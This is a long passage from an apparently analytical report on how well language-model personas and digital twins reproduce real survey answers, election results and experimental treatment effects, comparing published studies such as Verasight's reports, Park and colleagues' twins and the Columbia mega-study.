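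The personas' opinions were more tightly linked than people's. Barrie and Cerina resampled the human survey to allow for sampling error and missing answers, so they would not mistake chance for a difference between people and models.

When simulated voters hold overly consistent opinions, the error matters most to someone looking for unusual combinations of views. Many real voters want both higher pensions and less immigration, or both gun rights and legal abortion, and a campaign may want to know how many. The simulated electorate will contain too few of these people, even if it gets the share who favour each policy right.

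The same narrowing appears when personas answer open-ended questions. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When the models answered as members of a group, their answers varied less than those of real members, an effect the researchers call flattening. They argue that it results from training, which rewards a model for producing likely text and so works against a group's less common views. Raising the temperature adds variety, but the remedies the researchers tried only reduced the flattening.

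Simulated surveys also face a moral objection. A simulation that gives every blind person the same opinions repeats an old habit of letting outsiders speak for people who could speak for themselves. On this view, the harm is more serious than the money a company wastes when a survey is wrong about toothpaste buyers. Accurate answers would weaken the objection but probably not remove it.

Simulations are least reliable for people with rare combinations of characteristics. Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, so the two parts of that description suggest different answers, and the model has relatively little text by people who fit both. This weakens one of the main arguments for silicon sampling, that it can reach people whom pollsters find hard to recruit. The result contradicts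 earlier studies and press coverage, which had supposed that models might be most useful for these groups, where simulation would also save the most money.

### How much the prompt matters

Kennedy's group also found that reordering the facts in a persona shifted toplines by double digits. Nobody has a theory of whether age should come before religion, so a researcher has no grounds for preferring one result to another.

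Ordinary margins of error do not cover the effect of reordering a persona's description, which can change a result by ten points or more. For a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin on a result near 50% is about 3 percentage points either way. The same formula gives about 1 point for 10,000 simulated answers, but that figure describes only how much the result would change if the researcher ran the same prompt again. It does not account for the order of the description, let alone the gap between the personas and the public. Running a study with many different orders would at least reveal this instability, and it is inexpensive.

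Bisbee and colleagues also got significantly different answers when they used an identical prompt three months apart. A simulated poll may shift because the developer has updated the model rather than because people have changed their minds, and the customer often has no way of knowing. To avoid this, a company that tracks its reputation with personas would have to keep using exactly the same model, whose information about current events would become increasingly out of date.

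Kennedy's group calls the performance of unmodified language models impressive compared with other sources of synthetic data, given how easy the models are to use. But it says they fall far short of replacing opinion research.

### Verasight's reports

Verasight sells surveys of real people and would lose business if companies could do without them. It has published an unusually long series of tests in which it puts the same new questions to people and to personas of those people.

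In its first test, Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults in June 2025 and simulated each of them from demographic and political facts. It asked about approval of President Trump, voting intentions for Congress, and a housing and zoning question that the models were unlikely to have encountered before. The models' results on the two familiar questions differed from the human results by 4 to 23 points, according to the excerpt in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", as about 3% of people did. This hardly matters for Trump, because nearly everyone has an opinion of him. But a third of the public might have no view on an obscure regulation, and a simulation that always supplied one would show a public debate that doesn't exist.

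Errors for subgroups averaged about 8 points. Morris and Leff (2026) later put the average at 10 in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. The error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points for Black respondents, and errors for the smallest groups reached 30 points.

The 30-point figure deserves some caution because a group that makes up 1% of the sample has only 15 members. Even a model that knew each member's exact chance of disapproving could easily miss the group's actual result by 20 points by chance. But a representative sample of 1,500 Americans includes well over 100 Black respondents, so a 15-point error for them is too large to attribute to chance.

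Verasight then tried the obvious improvements in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, where Morris, Leff and Enns switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added each person's voting record and answer to an attitude question to the profiles. None of this reliably improved accuracy, and the extra information sometimes reduced it. Gui and Toubia similarly found that adding traits beyond a certain point made simulated shoppers less realistic. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but buyers should at least ask for evidence that richer profiles improve accuracy before paying more for them.

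For its fourth report, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025 and put them to 2,000 adults. Using outsiders' questions made it less likely that Verasight had picked ones the models would answer badly. The simulated answers failed to match the human pattern on political and non-political questions. Data in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* show that when people could tick several options, the model almost never chose some of the options they ticked. This is a problem for market research, which often uses long lists of options to discover reasons for buying that nobody at the company had thought of.

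### Where the personas did well

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* also reports small errors on two often-polled questions, where the twins missed the human results by 2.1 and 1.8 points. A poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so on those questions the twins were about as accurate as another poll. On newer questions, the error was as high as 12.8 points.

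Results like the first two are accurate but not very useful. Pollsters ask these questions every week, so anyone who wants to know the president's approval rating can look it up. A simulation is worth paying for only if it is more accurate than a free polling average or predicts answers to questions pollsters have not asked.

Electric Twin, which supplies simulated audiences, has a more favourable study. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology at New York University and the London School of Economics, said its simulated respondents fell within the same range as real people's responses on most of the questions tested, according to the trade publication CMOtech UK. Comparing the simulation with a range is reasonable because two human samples rarely agree exactly, but a wider range makes the test easier to pass.

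These comparisons also depend on the quality of the human sample. The Pew Research Center explains that polls of people who volunteer online have produced wrong results for young adults and for rare behaviours, such as believing conspiracy theories or supporting political violence. A simulation that matches a poor panel has reproduced the panel's errors, and a mismatch may be due to errors in the panel rather than in the simulation.

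The best result for personas so far comes from consumer research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. They tested it on 57 surveys, containing 9,300 human responses, in which people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed personal-care product. Personas that gave a number directly chose 3 far too often. When they instead answered in words and software converted the text into ratings, the results reached 90% of human test-retest reliability.

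That figure is easily mistaken for 90% accuracy. The researchers calculated the average rating for each of the products, once for people and once for personas, and correlated the two sets of averages. They then split the human respondents at random into two halves and correlated the halves with each other. The score is the first correlation divided by the second:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r(\text{personas},\ \text{people})}{r(\text{half of the people},\ \text{other half})}$$

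If the two human halves correlated at 0.8, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the personas correlated with people at 0.72. The division is fair because small human samples give noisy averages that no method could match perfectly. Despite the name "test-retest", nobody had to answer the same question twice.

So the figure measures how well the personas' ratings distinguish more appealing products from less appealing ones, which is useful to a company with 57 ideas and money to develop five. The researchers separately checked whether the personas were too enthusiastic overall by comparing the share of persona and human answers at each point on the scale, and found a close match. Neither check shows whether an individual persona gives the same answers as the person it represents, and good averages across products can hide errors for older or poorer customers. The surveys also don't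 record whether anyone went on to buy the product.

The demographic descriptions seemed to help. When the researchers removed them, the spread of ratings stayed realistic, but the score for telling products apart fell to about 50%. Taday Morocho and colleagues, by contrast, found that personas gave no clear overall improvement on the World Values Survey, but the tasks are quite different. Income obviously affects whether a persona would buy an expensive toothpaste, and people discuss toothpaste at length in online reviews. The method may not work equally well for opinions on immigration, or for a type of product that does not yet exist. Both companies also had a commercial interest in a good result.

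### The model may have read the answers

These comparisons carry an especially high risk that the model's training data included the survey's results. The American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey are public, and thousands of articles and papers discuss their findings. These surveys also repeat many questions for decades. Even if a model was trained before the latest round, its training data may include the results of earlier rounds, which are often similar because public opinion on most subjects changes slowly.

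The possibility that a model was trained on text about a survey casts more doubt on its successes than on its failures. If ChatGPT was trained on text about the election survey and still reversed the sign of so many coefficients, it would probably not have done better without that text. Questions about current events are an exception, because an outdated poll in the training data may make the model's answers less accurate.

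Memorisation could explain why personas in these studies match toplines better than other results. Newspapers print the share of the public that approves of the president, but they seldom print the share among Black Republicans, and almost never the correlation between approval and views on zoning. A model that had memorised published results would therefore do best on toplines and worse on subgroups and on links between opinions. But personas that gave the typical answer for their group could produce the same pattern, and a comparison with old data cannot show which explanation is right.

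Verasight's comparison of familiar and newer questions is more informative, because the same simulation did well on the familiar ones and badly on the newer ones. But newer questions may just be harder to predict. People have had years to align their opinion of Trump with their party's, but much less time to do the same for a zoning proposal.

This objection applies less to the Colgate-Palmolive surveys, because they were a company's private records and the model is unlikely to have seen them. For public opinion, the more convincing test is to record the personas' answers before the human result exists, as Verasight did for 14 Senate races in 2026.

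## Tests on people, questions and elections the model had not seen

An out-of-sample test uses answers or events that did not exist or were not public when the developer trained the model, so a good score cannot come from memorised results. If researchers also finalise the simulated answers before the human ones arrive, they can't try dozens of prompts and keep the one that fits best.

Some of these tests are harder than others. When researchers put old questions to new people, the model cannot have memorised any one person's answers. But its training text may show how Americans in general answer, and the model may need little else to score well. New questions remove much of this help. So does an election that has not yet taken place, although the training text may still contain months of polls.

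### Twins of people who gave interviews

The best-known figure for digital twins is 85%, from the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,052 interviewed Americans. The twins ran on GPT-4o and picked the same option as their humans on 68.85% of questions from the General Social Survey. When the humans answered again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The twins therefore agreed with people about 85% as often as people agreed with themselves (68.85 / 81.25).

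The score also needs a lower benchmark. The 2026 revision, in which Claude Opus 5.5 plays the participants, includes a rule that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. The rule is right 59.3% of the time, or 75% after the same division.

| Basis of the answer | Same answer as the person | Divided by retest figure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
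| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column uses the most common answer, rather than zero, as its baseline. The demographic persona barely improves on that baseline, while the interview persona gets halfway from it to the person's own consistency. That is a good result, given that the interview mostly didn't ask the survey's questions.

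Two years of progress in language models improved the interview twins' scores surprisingly little, from 85% to 87%. This comparison slightly understates the improvement, because the researchers had meanwhile removed 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview. Deleting a random 80% of the two-hour interview's transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The twins did much worse on economic games played for real money, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Park and colleagues put the choices in five such games on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap between each twin and its human. The gap was 0.39 for random choices, 0.28 when everyone was given the average choice, and 0.21 between people's own choices two weeks apart. For every type of simulation it was between 0.27 and 0.29, so the interviews added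 nothing useful.

The simulated players' average choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money, and more information about the person did not change this. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, the 85% figure gives a company little reason to trust simulations to predict what customers will do with their money.

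Three of the researchers co-founded Simile and a fourth owns equity in it, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The participants agreed only to academic use, so Simile has to build its commercial twins from other data, and neither the 85% nor the later 92% was measured on those twins.

### The mega-study

Park's group used questions that have been on the General Social Survey for decades. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of the mega-study, describes a harder test by a team based mostly at Columbia University. The team started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. In an earlier test on that dataset, twins had reached an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of the retest figure, which seemed to confirm the results from the interviews.

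Between April and June 2025 the researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including luxury goods, online privacy and the sharing of false news. They preregistered the studies, publishing the 164 outcomes and the main measures of success in advance. 1,784 people took part, and each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers also ran personas with less information.

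| What the model received | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

When people answered the older questions twice, their second answers scored about 0.82 against their first. Nobody answered the new questions twice, so this is only a rough ceiling for them. With no information about the person, the model got more than halfway from random answers to that ceiling. The full profile added 0.014, nearly all of it from the demographic facts. The remaining difference, between 0.746 and 0.748, is small enough to be chance.

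The profiles helped the model tell people apart, as the second column shows, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. It is similar to the correlation between height and intelligence, and would make a poll of 200 people only as precise as one of 208. The model's averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation on a typical outcome. The researchers roughly calculated that asking ten randomly chosen people would have estimated the averages equally well.

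Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone agrees that they care about their family and disagrees that they enjoy being cheated, so a simulation that gets these averages right will score well across questions even if it cannot predict how two people differ. Peng and colleagues instead compared people on one question at a time, which is the comparison a company needs to know who will buy its product.

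A short calculation shows why the full profiles could raise the correlation without making the answers more accurate. Let *s* be the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of the human answers, and *r* the correlation between them. If the averages match, the average squared error, as a share of the human variance, is

$$1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

Giving everyone the average human answer makes *s* zero, so the error is 1. The twins improve on this only if *s* is less than 2*r*. With a correlation of 0.2, their answers would have to vary less than 40% as much as people's do, and the error would be lowest at 20%. On a typical question in the mega-study, they varied 63% as much, which gives an error of about 1.14.

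The twins' answers therefore vary too little to look like a real sample, but still more than is justified by the little the model can tell about each person. They varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%). Adding variety makes the sample look more realistic, but it makes the individual answers less accurate unless the correlation also rises. At the 93% spread that fine-tuning produced, a correlation of 0.2 would mean an error of 1.49.

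### How the twins went wrong, and for whom

The "funhouse mirrors" in the new title are five distortions, two of which concern how little the profiles changed the model's behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from its own human's, but by only 0.175 from those of a persona with no personal facts and 0.132 from those of one given only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stay too close to the model's default answers and, where they depart from them, rely too heavily on demographic stereotypes.

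The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those who held moderate political views or attended religious services moderately often. Part of this may be because some people answer more consistently than others. Park and colleagues found that demographic personas were 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the education group they predicted best than for the one they predicted worst. For twins built from interviews and survey answers, the gap was 2.7 points, while the groups differed by 3.5 points in how often they repeated their own answers. For religious attendance, however, these twins had a larger gap than the demographic personas.

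The correlations were higher on social questions, such as those about conflict or personality, and on questions about how people deal with technology. They were lower on politics, and lower still on questions where one answer is more respectable than the others. This is a problem for pollsters, who might hope to use twins to avoid the embarrassment that makes people answer less truthfully.

The remaining distortions are that the twins held skewed opinions and were too knowledgeable and rational. They were more trusting of other people than the humans they simulated were, and more willing to pay taxes for universal health care. They were also more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants and found targeted advertising less intrusive. An employer that used twins to test reactions to an AI hiring system would probably overestimate how well people would receive it.

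The mega-study also gives an example of how familiar questions can mislead. People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in an experiment published long before, but none in a new version of it. Someone who had tested only the classic version would have concluded that twins share this human tendency, when the model may just have learned the published result.

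Using an old model does not seem to explain these results. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best results overall from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which raised the average correlation to 0.23. None of these models is among the best available now, however.

Part of the pattern reversed when Park and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, both interviews and survey answers. The twins matched their own humans on 73% of answers and a persona with no personal facts on 64%. With demographics alone, those figures were 61% and 75%. The improvement may be due to the model, the richer data or the questions, which were old ones about social attitudes. Later analyses suggest that the questions matter a great deal.

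### Why more detail adds so little

Ahn and colleagues separated the reasons why one person's answer differs from the average. Suppose Rosa rates most companies highly but rates her bank poorly. Her generosity is a general trait, which a personality test might pick up, while her view of the bank is specific to one question. In Twin-2K-500, 61% of the variation persisted when people answered the same questions again. General tendencies accounted for about 6 percentage points of that, and views about particular questions accounted for the other 55.

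The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the question-specific views. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of those views, so the views are fairly predictable. But a profile compiled before anyone has thought of the question will include the relevant facts only by luck.

The twins contained some information about the individuals they were modelled on. They explained 4.4% of the variation in the mega-study, but almost none when the researchers swapped the predictions between participants. On ten questions in Twin-2K-500 about support for policies, the question-specific views that the twins captured accounted for 13.4% of the variation. On 29 other questions, the figure was only 0.4%, although people's views were nearly as stable. This is probably because policy opinions tend to go together, so someone's party and other opinions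 predict many of them.

Most earlier research could not have revealed this problem. Ahn and colleagues examined 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers and found that 35 checked only the averages. Only six compared the simulation with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer alone would have done.

Better use of the same profiles would bring only limited improvement. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, to predict answers to each new question from the participants' profiles. Unlike the twins, XGBoost learned from other people's answers to that question. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the participants' actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation was about the same as XGBoost's after training on about 180 people.

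This is the best argument for twins in the mega-study. With twins, a researcher can sort people without interviewing anyone about as well as a conventional program could after 180 interviews. But the 180 interviews also give the researcher a good estimate of the average, which the twins do not.

Reorganizing the profiles has improved accuracy slightly. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each person's answers as three accounts, covering background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. For 100 people from Twin-2K-500, this raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with one small model and 1.2 with another. Most of the gain came from the account of preferences and appeared in questions about prices, which is consistent with Ahn's finding that a profile helps when it contains something close to the question.

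### Predicting new answers in Taiwan

If related answers are what matters, a shorter, better-chosen profile might work as well as a long one. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this with a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave language models five demographic facts about each respondent and that person's answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict the answers to 14 others. Each of the 14 had at least one related question among the 28. For example, a model asked whether someone trusted political parties already had that person's answers about trust in other institutions.

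The best of three models, Qwen3.5, gave the exact answer 52.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 46.6%. A random forest, a conventional program that combines many decision trees, scored 58.3% after training on the answers of about 960 other respondents. The researchers say the language model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. That is true of the raw scores, but the model's improvement over always choosing the most common answer was a little under half the random forest's.

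Even this test was easier for the models than a new survey would be. The prompts included the population's distribution of responses, which a pollster would not have for a question that had never been asked. The survey was also public before the researchers ran the models, so the models could have memorised some of it, although they are much less likely to have memorised one respondent's answers than a headline result. The test mainly adds a comparison of topics, in a language and a party system that few other studies cover.

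Accuracy was 67% on which party would do most for welfare, where the answer follows closely from a person's party. It was 23% on where the respondent stood between independence and unification with China, the central division in Taiwanese politics. Exact answers to that question are harder to predict because its scale has 11 points, but the trained program still got 56% right. So the profiles contained useful information that the language models failed to turn into correct predictions.

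Developers train assistants to avoid some political statements, so caution about a sensitive subject might have caused the failure. Ku and colleagues tested this by disabling the part of each model that produces refusals. On the independence question, one model's accuracy then fell from 28% to 19%, while another's rose from 12% to 19%. Caution may have lowered the second model's accuracy, but it doesn't explain the general failure.

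The trained program's answers also varied too little, with a spread averaging 72% of the human figure, compared with 67% to 85% for the language models. Prediction itself therefore causes part of the shortfall, because a best guess leaves out whatever the guesser doesn't know. A simulated sample needs to restore the missing variety without confusing one person with another.

### The 2026 elections

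The most demanding tests concern events that had not happened when the model was trained. In June 2026, Verasight compared 1,000 personas running on GPT-5.4 with its own interviews and found a hint of this difficulty. The personas were least accurate on whether people had heard of recent US military action in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error across questions only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

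In November Verasight published a full test covering 14 competitive races, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed breakdown of the population, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

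| | Personas | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates. The typical error is a root mean square, which means squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root, so that large misses count for more. It combines a lean shared by all the races with errors particular to each race, and the two can be separated:

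$$\text{race-by-race error} = \sqrt{\text{typical error}^2 - \text{average lean}^2}$$

This gives 6.0 points for the personas and 5.1 for the polls. About half of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller lean towards Republicans.

A difference of 0.9 points across 14 races is small, and so is a difference of one correctly predicted winner. The test is stronger evidence that personas failed to beat polls than that polls are much better. It still weakens the commercial case for personas, because polling averages are free to read and the simulation depended on survey data.

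The personas may have leaned Republican because Verasight had matched them to the 2024 electorate, which chose Donald Trump, while 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. The errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are hard to infer from a party or a previous vote. A campaign would particularly want to understand these groups.

Later polls were often much more accurate. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final surveys of five organisations in the six closest Senate races, all of which Democrats won. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson. These simple averages cover fewer races than Verasight's figures, so the two are not directly comparable. But they suggest that some pollsters picked up information in the last weeks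 that was not available to a forecast fixed in early autumn. Emerson's result shows that polls of real people can also have large errors. Every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats, as the personas had done.

Verasight, which sells human surveys, could have made a rival method look bad by implementing it poorly. Committing to its forecasts in advance prevents it from picking the worst version afterwards, but not from choosing a weak design at the start, so tests by other groups are useful. Futurism reported that Aaru, a startup that sells such forecasts, used a simulated electorate and wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 presidential election, though one wrong prediction in a close race is weak evidence against a method.

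Political scientists at Amsterdam and Oxford provide a better comparison in *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026). They simulated voters for the 2026 elections to the House of Representatives. They gave their personas invented biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, then took them through the steps people are thought to follow when answering survey questions. The simulated voters gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

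If polls for the House understated Democrats by about as much as Verasight's Senate averages did, the true lead would have been around 12 or 13 points, and the personas would still have overstated it by about six points. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias. Adding biographies and memories to purely demographic personas moved the result towards the Democrats, which was the right direction, but the result overshot the polls.

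In the same election year, one group's personas leaned to the right of the result and the other's leaned to the left of the polls. The size and even the direction of the error depend on how the personas were built, so a customer who has heard that language models are left-wing cannot correct the results just by taking a few points off the Democrats' share.

### Do personas exaggerate group differences or shrink them?

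Studies also disagree about whether simulated personas understate or exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In the Senate test, the simulated divides correlated at 0.79 with those in CNN's Voter Poll, so the personas usually had the direction right, but the divides were too small. Two months earlier, Smith and colleagues at Pew had found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

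The way researchers obtain answers from the model could produce both results, even if the model has the same information about the two parties in each case. In the earlier example of a policy that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favour, personas that always gave the likelier answer turned a 40-point gap into a 100-point one. If the model has to state probabilities, as in the Senate test, its estimates may be closer to 50%, such as 60% and 40%, which would shrink the gap to 20 points.

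Some evidence fits the idea that simulations exaggerate divisions when personas pick answers and understate them when the model gives probabilities. In Verasight's first experiment, where each persona picked an answer, the model exaggerated the support for both sides of a housing question. In the company's June 2026 test, where the model gave probabilities, simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough and simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough. The estimates were off by 11.7 points for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, about twice the error for the whole population. Park and colleagues, whose simulations picked answers, found exaggerated divisions. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real people and 0.57 among demographic personas. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced it only to 0.38.

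Pew's results fit too, if its personas tended to give the likeliest answer. But these studies also differ in their models, profiles and questions, so the method of answering may not be the cause.

In the June test, the model understated the differences between parties but did not make Black voters, young people or graduates look less united than they are. This counts against hedged probabilities as the explanation, because they should have affected all of these groups. The way Verasight built the personas may explain the result instead. It took race, age and education from real census records, which do not include politics, and then used separate statistical models to assign each persona a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote. If those assignments were not properly linked, the sample would contain too many Democrats who held conservative views or had voted for Trump, and a language model would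 be right to place them in the middle.

The subject of the question may also matter. The Senate test was about votes, while Pew's covered public opinion more widely. Because the great majority of partisans vote for their own party's candidate, a simulation can exaggerate the gap between the parties' votes only a little, but it can understate it by a lot. Views on policy overlap much more, so a simulation could exaggerate or understate the gap between the parties.

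Researchers could cheaply tell these explanations apart by giving one model the same personas and questions twice, asking once for single answers and once for probabilities. The questions would need to include some on which the groups nearly agree and others on which they differ widely. Until then, a campaign that buys a simulated breakdown of voters should ask the supplier which method it used, because the breakdown may greatly exaggerate the differences between groups or hide real disagreement.

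## Predicting experiments and choosing messages with simulated audiences

A breakdown of voters shows a campaign its current support, but to choose an advertisement, the campaign also needs to know how much each version would change people's minds. Researchers call this change a treatment effect. It is the average answer of people who saw a message minus the average answer of similar people who did not. With personas, researchers ask one set the question without the message and another set the same question with it, then do the same subtraction.

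A message's effect is the difference between average responses with and without it, so a simulation can get both averages wrong and still estimate the effect well, or get both nearly right and estimate it badly. For example, a leaflet might raise average support for spending on buses from 60 to 62 out of 100.

| | No leaflet | Leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Personas too keen on buses | 70 | 72 | 2 |
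| Personas too easily persuaded | 60 | 66 | 6 |

The keen personas are wrong by 10 points both times, but the errors cancel and the effect they predict is exactly right. The easily persuaded ones are wrong by at most 4 points, yet the effect they predict is three times too large. So the accuracy of personas in opinion polls, which has been poor, doesn't show whether they will succeed at this task.

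### The archive of survey experiments

The best-known test is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). It covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4, then a leading model, descriptions of invented Americans along with the text participants had read and the questions that followed. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as people's forecasts.

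In 2026, *Nature* published a revised version by Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and describes the model's accuracy more modestly, as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the end of GPT-4's training data, so memorised results do not explain it. The model had probably trained on older experiments about similar subjects, but human experts also base their forecasts on past experiments, and a campaign would have no reason to object to the model doing so.

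GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately than their order. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the *Nature* study. He also notes that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. But Pew found especially large errors for Republicans when it asked digital twins for their opinions. Both results can be true if a model misjudges what Republicans think by about the same amount with and without the message.

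### Why the right order can be enough

A campaign might have four messages that change support for its candidate as follows, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Message | Effect on people | Effect on personas |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | +3 | +6 |
| Hospitals | +2 | +4 |
| Candidate's record | +1 | +2 |
| Attack on the opponent | −1 | −2 |

Every simulated effect is wrong by a factor of two, but the correlation between simulated and real effects is 1. The campaign would choose the cost-of-living message and drop the attack whether it used the simulated effects or the real ones.

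A scientist planning an experiment on the hospital message would be in trouble. If answers typically spread 20 points around their average, the true effect of 2 points is 0.1 SD, but the simulation puts it at 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That is 1,600 for the true effect and only 400 for the simulated one. With 400 per group, the experiment would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect, and the scientist might conclude that the message does nothing. A campaign would run into the same problem if it used the simulation to decide whether advertising was worth the money at all, since that depends on how many votes it wins.

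Real simulations don't get the order perfectly right either. If the true effects of *k* messages follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, and the predictions have a correlation of *r* with them, the message with the highest prediction will have an expected true effect of

$$\mu + r\,\sigma\,e_k$$

where *e*ₖ is the expected value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten messages. So a correlation of 0.4 brings 40% of the gain that perfect knowledge would.

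A campaign could also test the messages on people, but a small pilot has its own errors. The table below assumes ten messages whose effects average 2 points and vary by 1, with answers that again spread 20 points. The last column shows how many people would have to see each message for a choice based on a human pilot to be equally good.

| Correlation with real effects | Expected effect of the chosen message | People needed per message |
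|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 76 |
| 0.85 | 3.3 | 1,041 |

Even a simulation whose predictions had a correlation of only 0.4 with messages' real effects would replace a pilot study of about 760 people. Messages differ so little in their effects that the results of small human tests are mostly noise, so a mediocre simulation is more useful for choosing messages than for polling.

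But the 0.85 in the bottom row probably overstates how well a model can distinguish between a campaign's drafts on one subject. Hewitt's group calculated it across experiments on many subjects, so a model could score well partly by knowing that people change their minds more easily on some subjects than on others. The closest evidence on a campaign's task comes from a second archive in the *Nature* study, with 606 effects from 15 large experiments that each tested many treatments. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations there, though they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

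Simulation can legitimately reduce the number of people needed to test messages. A health department with ten drafts of a vaccination leaflet could test each on 1,000 people, or drop seven drafts after a simulation and test the other three. The second plan needs 3,000 participants instead of 10,000, and spares the rest from reading leaflets that might have confused them or put them off. The department should also ask its own staff for predictions, because Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. If it can afford some human testing, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps divide a budget between human participants and simulated predictions.

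Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, in which one team chooses a message using personas, another chooses from the same drafts using a human pilot, and both choices are then tested on new people. Ashokkumar's group came close by using its archives to assess how well the model selects interventions, but those archives contain only treatments that researchers had already thought worth testing on people. A campaign's first drafts may be easier to sort because some are plainly bad, or harder because they are all so similar.

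### Realistic answers, unreliable effects

A supplier can usually show a customer that its personas' answers resemble people's, but not that the personas predict the effects of new messages, because nobody has measured those effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined whether a resemblance in answers is enough to show that personas can predict effects. They used an experiment that had tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, and had three inexpensive models answer as each participant.

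On a typical question, the language models missed the participant's answer by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about as much as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, which missed by 23 to 24. But when predicting treatment effects, the language models were off by about 9 points on average, twice as much as the regressions. Across countries, the language models' errors in predicting answers were barely correlated with their errors in predicting treatment effects (a correlation of 0.10).

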